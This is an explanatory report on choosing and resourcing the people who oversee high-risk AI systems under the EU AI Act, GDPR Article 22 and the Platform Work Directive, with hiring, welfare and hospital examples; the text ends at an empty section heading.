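# Choosing and Resourcing the People Who Oversee High-Risk AI Systems

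## High-risk AI systems and the people assigned to oversee them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of having people watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. Employers use AI to rank job applicants, banks to score borrowers, welfare agencies to assess claims and hospitals to assist in surgery. The main European Union law on these uses is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a handful of practices, sets strict duties for high-risk AI systems, and sets few or none for most others. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so organisations must find people to carry it out. Those people, together with their powers, time, tools and procedures, make up an oversight arrangement.

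Providers and deployers share the duties. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not anyone pays. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for something other than private purposes. (Both definitions come from Article 3 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* reprints beside the oversight rules.) A software company that sells a tool for ranking CVs is a provider, and a furniture maker that buys the tool to fill vacancies is a deployer. A welfare agency that builds and runs its own system is both. A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to, and take on a provider's heavier duties. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, warns that this can happen when an organisation uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk task such as sifting CVs.

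### What makes a system high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk.

One route to high-risk status is through product safety law. Annex I to the Act lists existing EU laws on products, including medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an assessment by an independent body. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's definition of a safety component, which is now a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or whose failure endangers them. Software that keeps a surgical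 instrument inside the planned area would presumably qualify, but software that only makes the robot's controls more convenient would not, unless its failure could hurt someone.

The other route is a list of uses. Annex III names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

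Within each area, only the uses specified in the Act count. Three often come up in discussions of oversight, and the European Commission describes cases of each in the draft. In hiring, a tool compares CVs with a job description or past hiring data and produces scores, a "top 5" list or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". In credit, a system uses income, payment history and similar data to estimate whether a private person will repay a loan. This use excludes systems that assess only companies and systems that detect financial fraud. In welfare, a system works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much they should receive and for how long, and makes a recommendation to a case handler.

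In all of these, the deciding factor is the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has in mind for it. Authorities determine this from the provider's sales material, its technical documentation and the instructions for use, which are the provider's directions to the deployer on using and overseeing the system. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising promotes them.

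Under what the European Commission calls the filter, a provider may exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a proper human review follows, or prepares material for an assessment. The Commission wants these conditions read narrowly. For example, a provider can exempt a chatbot that gives a case handler facts, such as the applicant's age, for deciding a claim to care or healthcare benefits, but a chatbot that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision. A provider can never exempt a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance at work or reliability.

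High-risk status is no ban. The system may go on the market and into use, subject to the duties.

### Why a human reviewer does not take a system out of the class

In the draft guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that involving people does not change whether a system counts as high-risk, even when a person makes the final decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which adding a person does not change. The kind of involvement can matter only as evidence that the system qualifies for the exemption because its task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. A provider cannot get the exemption simply by requiring that a human take part.

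In one example, recruiters who use the CV-ranking tool keep full discretion to override it (replace or reverse its output), but the tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. In another, a system flags suspicious applications for sickness benefit, and a case handler then investigates each flagged claim. This system is also high-risk because the flag alone can lead to delay, suspension or closer scrutiny.

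Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a formal model of liability for AI oversight, reads the draft more leniently. He writes that adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output, which suggests that adding one who can might do so. But the draft contains no such condition, and the recruiters in its own example can overturn the output. A deployer should therefore treat good oversight as a duty that comes with the high-risk label, never as a way to escape it.

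The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and an extended consultation ran until 23 July. In September the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described the text as a draft, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised adoption by the end of 2026, but *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, finds no formal timetable. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The point about human involvement still looks fairly safe to rely on, because it follows from how the Act itself ties high-risk classification to a system's intended purpose.

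### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. Shortly before the first date, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates.

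The lawmakers said the delay was mainly because the technical standards on how providers should comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Organisations planning their oversight now therefore lack much of the detailed guidance they were supposed to have.

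The European Parliament and Council set different rules for private and public users of high-risk systems already on the market. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so it also applies to further copies of an unchanged product. A private employer with an old ranking tool could therefore stay outside the rules for years, though software rarely goes unchanged for that long. For high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

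### Users and overseers

Providers and deployers are usually organisations. Users and overseers are individual people within the deployer, and their roles are easily confused. The user works with the system's output, such as a recruiter who reads a ranking or a case handler who receives a recommendation. The organisation assigns the overseer to monitor the system and intervene when needed. The current text of the human oversight article, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, refers to overseers as "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company.

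Article 14 does not specify whether the user and the overseer must be different people. A recruiter may use a tool's ranking to draw up a shortlist and also be formally responsible for noticing when the tool starts to mark down applicants with career breaks. Elsewhere, an analyst who never handles applications may monitor rejection rates across a whole agency and have the authority to suspend the tool. Combining the roles costs little, and a small organisation may have no alternative, but it means asking someone to doubt a tool they also depend on for their daily work.

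That doubt is hard to keep up because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act mentions few psychological concepts by name, but this is one of them. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Bauer cites a 2023 randomised crossover experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians diagnosed tears of the anterior cruciate ligament in the knee from MRI scans, both with and without AI help. Of the errors they made with AI help, 45.5 per cent were attributable to automation bias. This indicates that medical training alone does not protect against automation bias, but because the figure is a share of errors, it does not show how often the clinicians were wrong or whether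 the AI improved their diagnoses on balance.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents often describe human oversight with three phrases for where a person stands in relation to the system's decisions. None of these phrases appears in Article 14.

A human in the loop takes part in each decision, and the system's output has no effect until that person acts. For example, a case handler is in the loop if they must approve every recommendation on unemployment benefit before the agency pays. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can step in. For example, a control room operator might monitor an AI system as it adjusts the pressure in a town's water supply, ready to take over by hand. A human in command decides whether, when and for what purpose the organisation uses the system. For example, a head of recruitment is in command if they decide that the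 ranking tool may sort applications for warehouse jobs but not for apprenticeships, and can withdraw it altogether.

One arrangement can include all three positions, filled by one person or several. The phrases partly overlap with another division, which separates oversight of single outputs, of the system as a whole and of legal compliance.

None of the phrases describes how good the oversight is. A person in the loop, which sounds like the strictest form, can approve two hundred recommendations a day and read almost none of them. A person can also be in the loop for some cases and absent for others. One hiring example in the European Commission's draft is a tool that runs background checks on applicants and labels them low, medium or high risk. Human review is formally part of the process, but in high-volume hiring an employer may drop the "high risk" candidates before a caseworker opens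 their files, so no human reviews the applicants whom the tool wrongly labels high risk.

### The same tool in two organisations

If a firm with 60 employees and a national employment agency both use the same system to match candidates to vacancies, the system is high-risk in both places for the same reason.

The firm fills perhaps eight posts a year. Its only personnel manager chose the tool, uses it and is the obvious candidate to oversee it. She has time to read every application herself and compare her view with the tool's ranking. But with so few vacancies, she could hardly tell whether a skewed result came from bias in the tool or from chance. She may also have no colleague who understands the software, and the managing director may press her to fill a post within days.

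The agency's difficulties are almost the reverse. It has data on many thousands of jobseekers, enough to reveal a pattern of errors, and it can employ specialists to look for one. But its caseworkers may rely heavily on the system to manage large volumes of applications, as the European Commission notes of such agencies in the draft, and each caseworker sees only a small fraction of the cases. The one who first suspects a fault may be several levels of management away from anyone with the authority to switch the system off, and in the meantime the fault affects jobseekers across the country.

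Both organisations need overseers because the tool is classified as high-risk, but the classification doesn't determine whom each should choose, how many, or what authority and support they should have. The firm could easily have a second person read every application, but this would be far too expensive for the agency. A team of analysts would suit the agency, though it would have almost nothing to analyse in the firm.

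## What the law requires an oversight arrangement to take into account

The AI Act covers human oversight in several articles. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 13 sets out what providers must explain to deployers. Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people and monitor the system. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Most of these duties do not apply yet, but data protection law already sets conditions for human involvement in many of the same decisions. A directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further than either the AI Act or data protection law.

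### Measures in proportion to the risk

Under Article 14, in the amended text published by the European Commission, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers normal use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score without opening their files. Oversight matters most for residual risk, which remains after the system's other safeguards have been applied. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants may pass every accuracy test and still misread the CV of someone who trained abroad.

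Article 14(3) requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, including whether it can be reversed, as a wrong benefit payment usually can and a surgical cut cannot. Autonomy is how far the system acts without waiting for a person. Context includes the setting and the people affected, so the same job-matching tool could call for different measures in a firm of 60 people and in a national employment agency. The Act has no scale for weighing these factors against each other. It allows lighter oversight where less is at stake, but it can hardly allow no oversight at all, since every system in question is high-risk.

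A system's autonomy is easy to underestimate. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. Many systems cannot recognise a case they are not equipped to handle, or have no mechanism for passing it on. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that finds a conflict between income records and the income an applicant declared. The system should alert a case handler, but it may issue a decision instead if no one designed it to raise an alert. Overseers of more autonomous systems therefore have to find more of the problems without being prompted.

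Article 14(3) also divides oversight measures into those the provider builds into the system, when technically feasible, and those it leaves to the deployer. The provider may use either or both. In a hiring tool, a built-in measure might block rejection letters until a recruiter has opened the file. A deployer measure might require a second recruiter to reread a sample of low-ranked applications every week. The provider identifies both measures, but the second takes up the deployer's staff time for as long as it uses the tool. An organisation should therefore find out how much oversight work a product will require from its staff before buying it.

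### Five things overseers must be able to do

Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, using the tools and methods available
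- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

Overseers need more than a well-designed screen to do some of these things. A case handler can disregard a recommendation to stop someone's benefit before it takes effect, but reversing it afterwards means restoring the payment, which may require access to another computer system and another department's permission. Overseers can choose not to use the system only if somebody can still do the work without it. Bringing a system to a safe state does not always mean switching it off, because a surgical robot that loses power with an instrument inside the patient could do more damage than one that keeps running.

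Article 14's requirement on automation bias is modest, since nobody has to show that overseers resist it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, for experienced radiologists as well as beginners. A warning in the instructions seems unlikely to protect them much better than their experience did.

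Article 14(4) binds the provider, and the deployer's duties are in Article 26, so responsibility for a failure depends on its cause. If the screen gives a recruiter no way to see what a score means, the provider has probably failed to enable correct interpretation. The deployer is at fault if the screen explains the score but the recruiter has only twenty seconds per applicant.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

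The Act specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This wide exception lets legislators decide whether to require the second check in fields where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

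Recital 73 of the Act, which explains the rule but is not binding, says that the two people may come from different organisations and that one may be the person operating the system. It also says that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the separate checks automatically. A shop that uses face recognition against known thieves could therefore count the guard at the monitor as one of the two. The meaning of "separately" is less clear. If the second person sees the first one's answer before looking at the images, the second check may add very little, but Article 14(5) does not expressly forbid this.

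### What falls to the deployer

A deployer starts with the instructions for use. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to describe in them the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also set out the human oversight measures, including the technical aids for interpreting outputs, and the computing resources and maintenance the system needs. An employer could learn from them, for example, that a tool is less reliable for applicants with foreign qualifications, and have its overseers review those applications more closely.

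The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, who must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the instructions. Article 26(2) requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This single sentence is the central rule on choosing and resourcing overseers. Its training requirement overlaps with the separate duty on AI literacy in Article 4.

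Under Article 26(3), deployers remain free to arrange their own staff, money and work when they put the provider's oversight measures into practice. The deployer may therefore choose how to carry out a measure but may not drop it. If the instructions require a qualified person to review every rejection before it goes out, an employer may give the job to a personnel manager, share it among three recruiters or perhaps hire an outside specialist, but it may not review only a monthly sample. If it cannot staff the measure as written, it needs a different product or a provider willing to redesign this one.

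Overseers also need a way to reach people who can act. Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. An organisation therefore has to decide who can order a suspension, including at night and at weekends if the system runs then.

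A financial institution that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty. This concession does not mention Article 26(2), so a bank that uses AI to score private borrowers still has to assign competent overseers.

Article 26 also gives deployers other duties, which may fall to the people who oversee the system. Deployers must ensure that the input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. The Act does not require overseers to do any of this, but a small organisation may have nobody else to do it.

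### Impact assessments and fines

Article 27, as adopted in 2024, requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It covers only Annex III systems, except those used in critical infrastructure. The national employment agency would have to do an assessment for its matching tool, but the 60-person firm with the same tool would not, because it is an ordinary private employer.

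The assessment required by Article 27 must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect and what specific harm it could do them. It must also explain how the deployer will implement human oversight according to the instructions, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including arrangements for internal governance and complaints. An agency that completes the assessment carefully will have a written oversight plan before the system handles its first case. Article 27 does not require this of private employers, but they would do well to write a plan anyway.

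Jovović, Gelmers and Hofman (2025), in *Ook in het arbeidsrecht krijgen we met de AI-verordening te maken*, an article for Dutch employment lawyers, warn employers of fines of up to 3 per cent. Article 99, as adopted in 2024, sets the ceiling at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. This applies to breaches of Article 26, so assigning someone without the necessary authority or support could in principle lead to a fine. It does not apply to breaches of Article 27, so national rules set the penalty for a missing impact assessment. Each member state also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

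### What the Act leaves open

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how much time an overseer should have for each case, how many cases one person can handle or how many overseers an organisation needs. Article 26(2) refers to "natural persons" in the plural, but this can hardly mean that every system needs two, since the requirement for two in one particular case under Article 14(5) would then be largely redundant. The Act sets no qualifications for overseers and does not define competence, authority or support. It does not specify how often a deployer must check the system or what share of errors overseers should catch, and it does not protect an overseer whose manager resents being contradicted.

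There is a case for this restraint, since no single figure for minutes per decision would suit both a surgical robot and a CV tool, and Article 26(3) deliberately leaves organisation to the deployer. However, a deployer may not learn that its arrangement is inadequate until an authority or a court says so. The EDPS makes the related criticism that if regulation rests on overly simple ideas of how oversight works, the resulting duties may be unclear or lack detail. The word "necessary" does at least mean that overseers must get whatever their task requires, and an employer who gives them less because the budget is small has a weak argument.

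### The draft standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. The draft European standard (prEN) for human oversight is prEN 18229-3, the third part of a framework on trustworthy AI. Older descriptions place human oversight in Part 1. The *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page from DIN, the German standards body, gives 7 August 2026 as the draft's publication date and 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry, which is open to comments from anyone. The draft may still change. Even the finished standard would be voluntary, but once the Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the system of a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

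The European standards bodies, CEN/CENELEC, describe their *AI trustworthiness framework* as primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It will therefore affect deployers mainly through the products and instructions they receive.

The standard is for sale, but DIN publishes its table of contents free of charge, which shows which problems the drafters thought needed their own clauses. Under risk management there are clauses on the "reaction timeframe", on real-time human intervention that is technically infeasible, on "overload and conflict" and on the review of oversight assignments. None of these phrases appears in Article 14. The first two clauses concern systems that work faster than anyone can respond, a problem the Act does not address. The reaction time is the time between a sign of trouble and the last moment at which intervention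 still prevents harm. If it is half a second, even a trained overseer with full authority and a stop button cannot intervene in time.

The contents also divide oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring needs someone watching throughout, whereas staff can schedule retrospective review for a convenient time. Further clauses cover measures that the deployer carries out, including conditions for using them and limits on residual risk. They also cover testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 mentions. For remote biometric identification, a clause covers the independence of reviewers, which the word "separately" leaves vague. The headings do not show what these clauses require, so for now they are useful as a list of questions to ask a provider.

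ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is a draft international standard covering human control and monitoring of AI systems in all types of organisation. On 24 November 2025 it reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies vote and comment on a draft. Comments through DIN closed on 16 February 2026, according to the draft's listing, and it appears not to have reached a later stage by early December. As its title indicates, the standard offers guidance, and following it would not by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

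### When data protection law treats a human decision as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan, a job or a benefit can easily have such effects. Having a human reviewer doesn't change how a system is classified under the AI Act, but it can change whether Article 22 applies. The restriction does not apply if the reviewer plays a genuine part in the decision. A decision that the reviewer approves without assessing it still counts as solely automated and may be unlawful.

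*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the AEPD, the Spanish data protection authority, cites European guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The AEPD also cites *SCHUFA* (2023), in which the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies on it decisively. A credit agency can therefore fall under Article 22 even though a bank employee signs the refusal.

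The AEPD judges whether a person's involvement counts by their power, preparation, independence and means. It calls power "competence", in the legal sense of being entitled to change the outcome. The AI Act lists competence alongside authority, and there it presumably means ability. A prison officer's involvement does not count if they handle a prisoner's computer-generated risk score but can change neither the score nor the judge's decision. An organisation can undermine independence by limiting how many results staff may dispute, or by spending so much on the system that people are reluctant to question it. Means include information, tools and time. The AEPD calculates that someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read 21 pages a minute, which is about right for an eight-hour day without a break.

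The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has written the fullest guidance. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), said that intervention becomes less meaningful as the time for each decision shrinks, but that no amount of time is ideal in every context. Where nobody has mastered both the subject and the algorithm, the draft suggested that the people who decide cases work in a team with colleagues who understand the system. The final version appeared on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override, training, and monitoring through measures such as the override rate (the share of reviewed outputs that overseers override). The accompanying press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025),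 presents the document as practical help, and the document has no separate binding force.

In August 2025 the authority used it in a letter to the Dutch tax administration about more than 100 automated tools that pick out tax returns and other cases for extra attention. The annexes, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), report that, by the administration's own account, people intervened in the process for more than three quarters of the tools. Nobody intervened for almost 15 per cent, and the administration did not know whether anyone did for a few others. The authority did not accept the first figure as sufficient and told the administration to examine whether the intervention was meaningful.

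The letter sets conditions for a decision not to count as solely automated. Employees must have all the data relevant to the decision and be able to weigh individual circumstances. They must also understand in outline how the tool selects cases, and be able and willing to go against it. If an unclear system or time pressure, including from understaffing, hampers them, the decision may still count as solely automated. According to the letter, human intervention after the decision is not enough to make this kind of profiling lawful. Only a small number of the tools used machine learning to set or weight their criteria, so organisations cannot assume that simple rule-based software is exempt from these rules.

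The EDPS has since turned its 2025 paper into a self-assessment tool, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026. It is for EU institutions, but a hospital or an employer can use it too. The EDPS states that it is not a formal compliance test and does not determine where the law requires oversight. One part applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and the other applies where operators supervise a system and have the authority to intervene. Like Article 14(3), the checklist ties the level of oversight to risk. Likely high risks to people's rights call for more formal and fail-safe oversight, while lower risks may justify something lighter. The checklist includes a question about whether operators have a maximum workload per shift, but doesn't suggest a number. The EDPS also considers a system badly designed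 if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and says an organisation should fix such a system before using it.

### Platform work

The Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) covers companies, such as ride-hailing and food delivery platforms, that organise paid work through websites or apps and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Article 10 requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee and evaluate the effect of individual decisions on workers. The people who do this must have the necessary competence, training and authority, expressly including the authority to override automated decisions. They also "enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

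The AI Act contains neither the staffing rule nor the job protection found in Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive. Like "necessary", "sufficient" sets no number, but it does require platforms to consider headcount. A platform with one excellent overseer for 50,000 couriers would struggle to defend that under Article 10. The job protection addresses a weakness in any arrangement that relies on employees to contradict a system their employer paid for. Because it applies to the oversight function, it should cover an overseer who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong, though courts will have to decide how far it covers careless work.

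The directive adds duties that take staff time. Platforms must evaluate the effect of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If they find a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of workers' rights, they must take the necessary steps, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. Any decision to suspend or close a worker's account must be made by a human. Under Article 11, workers can ask for a review of important decisions and must receive a reasoned written reply within two weeks. For breaches of these articles, the directive applies the GDPR's upper limit on fines, which is 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This exceeds the AI Act's ceiling for deployers.

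A directive takes effect mainly through national law, so what a platform must do now depends on the member state where the work takes place and on whether that state met the deadline of 2 December 2026. A delivery company that uses AI to allocate jobs according to couriers' behaviour will probably also fall under the AI Act's employment rules from a year after that deadline. Other employers have no duty under the directive, but its wording is still a good model for them because it specifies two things that overseers plausibly need everywhere.

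### The factors and their legal sources

An organisation that tailors an oversight arrangement to its own situation has to account for the following:

- The harm the system could do, whom it would affect, and the residual risk: Article 14(2) and (3) of the AI Act, and Article 27 for deployers that must do an impact assessment.
- How far the system acts by itself: Article 14(3).
- The context of use, including foreseeable misuse: Article 14(2) and (3).
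- The oversight measures the provider has built in and those it leaves to the deployer: Articles 13, 14(3) and 26(1).
- Whether overseers can understand the system, interpret its outputs and notice when it misbehaves: Article 14(4)(a) and (c).
- Automation bias: Article 14(4)(b).
- Reaction time. No article names it, but overseers who always act too late cannot intervene as Article 14(4)(e) intends. The draft prEN 18229-3 has a clause on it.
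- The power to disregard, override, reverse and stop, in practice as well as on paper: Articles 14(4)(d) and (e) and 26(2), and Article 22 of the GDPR for significant decisions about people.
- The competence and training of each overseer: Article 26(2).
- The number of overseers: two verifiers for remote biometric identification under Article 14(5), "sufficient human resources" for platforms under Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, and otherwise whatever Article 26(2) makes necessary.
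- Time, information, tools and other support: Article 26(2). The explicit references to time and workload come from the guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR.
- Protection for overseers who disagree with the system: Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive for platforms. Elsewhere the nearest source is the data protection guidance on independence.
- A route for reporting problems and suspending the system: Article 26(5).
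- The organisation's own resources and structure, within the measures the provider has indicated, and its duties under other laws: Article 26(3).

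## Dividing oversight into tasks and roles

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to suitable people, but each organisation has to work out which tasks that oversight involves. A company that names one "overseer" for its hiring tool still has to decide whether that person should reread applications, track rejection rates or deal with complaints of discrimination. These tasks require different skills and information, and few people have all of them.

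*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for dividing up the work of oversight, developed from a 2025 seminar of psychologists, computer scientists, lawyers and others. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, so a recruiter who happens to notice mistakes is not overseeing the system unless someone has given them that job. Members of the group tried the method on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, filling in the forms themselves. This shows that people can apply it to very different systems, but not that organisations which use it catch more errors.

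### The task, the layers and the loop

The method starts from what Gaube and colleagues call the task layer, which consists of the task that the AI system does or assists, the system itself, any users and the organisation around them, including its rules and reporting lines. The oversight layer has four matching parts: the oversight task, any technology that supports it, the overseers and the organisation of their work. Overseers watch the whole task layer, so they may find that the software works properly and the problem is a recruiter who misreads the scores or a deadline that leaves time to read only the scores.

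Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into at least three:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs as they occur. A radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight deals with the system's behaviour over many cases. A system designer notices that accuracy is slipping and retrains the model.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining.

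In every layer, overseers monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor again to see what changed. Intervening can mean passing the matter to another layer, as when a radiologist who keeps seeing the same error reports it to the people who can change the system.

An organisation can use the loop to check its plans by confirming that each step in each layer has a named person, though one person can fill several roles. A dashboard that shows a fall in one group's scores doesn't help if nobody has the job of looking at it. Whoever looks at it must also be able to recognise the fall as a problem and have a workable way to respond.

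### A hiring system, field by field

Gaube and colleagues turn the method into a template and illustrate it with a hiring case. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. The system transcribes the answers, and an evaluation module trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit from 0 to 100 per cent.

The template begins with the task layer, where the group enters the goal (assessing applicants against the job requirements), the main risk (unfair discrimination) and the outcomes to measure (time-to-hire and the later performance of the people hired). Under "AI system", they record that the evaluation is fully automated and that poor sound causes transcription errors, which get worse if the applicant's first language is not English and can lower the score. Under "humans", they enter a hiring manager, who uses the scores to choose whom to invite but may ignore them.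 Under "organisation", they note that the manager answers to a group leader for filling posts successfully and quickly, and that a human resources group sets the hiring process.

The known weakness largely determines what the overseers must look for. The group divides the work among three kinds of overseer:

| Field | Hiring manager (real-time) | Technician (systemic) | Compliance officers (compliance) |
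|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Assessing applicants, using the score | Assessing technical benchmarks | Assessing fairness problems |
| Tools | Warnings about transcription errors and poor sound | Dashboard of benchmarks and fairness measures | None listed |
| Monitors | Sound, accents and transcription errors for each applicant | Shifts in scores between groups over time | Whether reported problems are fairness issues |
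| Decides | By training, duties and own discretion | The same | The same |
| Intervenes | Ignores the score and assesses the applicant independently | Warns the others, stops the evaluation module | Warns the others, stops the module, suggests fixes |

Each kind of overseer documents problems by reporting them to the other two.

When Gaube and colleagues filled in the template, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread across two formally designated overseers, and concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions. They do not identify the two, but the technician and a compliance officer seem the most likely pair. Both receive the hiring manager's reports, can stop the module, and act at their own discretion. If the manager reports that the system keeps garbling the answers of Polish applicants, each could reasonably assume that the other is dealing with it.

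*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) formally defines this problem. Roughly, someone is responsible for an outcome if they could have prevented it, and responsibility is diffused if more than one person could have. Redesigning the decision procedure can remove the diffusion. In the hiring case, the company could let only the technician stop the module, but then nobody could stop it when the technician was ill. Letting both keep the power and writing down who must act first, on what evidence and by when would be safer. For example, the technician must stop the module if transcription errors for any language group exceed a set level, and a compliance officer must do so if the technician has not responded within a working day.

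In the completed template for the hiring case, the field for each overseer's authority is also blank. Gaube and colleagues let users skip points that do not matter in their setting, but a deployer should not skip this one, since Article 26(2) requires overseers to have authority.

### The same template in a hospital

In the medical case, an AI system flags suspected bleeding on head CT scans and moves urgent scans up the radiologists' list. As in hiring, the person who uses the tool (here, the reporting radiologist) also oversees it in real time. The main difference is in systemic oversight, which a technician handles in the hiring case. At the hospital, senior radiologists, clinical safety teams and system designers share this work, with weekly or monthly reviews and extra ones after incidents. Clinicians are included because judging whether a missed bleed mattered takes medical knowledge.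 By the same reasoning, an employer might have an experienced recruiter work with its technician, because the technician can see that scores have fallen but not whether this is hurting good applicants.

The hospital also relies less on discretion. It escalates critical findings under fixed rules, a governance committee can limit the AI to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. Regulators and accreditation bodies outside the hospital also oversee compliance. But Gaube and colleagues list diffusion of responsibility as a risk here too, so setting up a committee does not settle who has to act.

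### Who can see what

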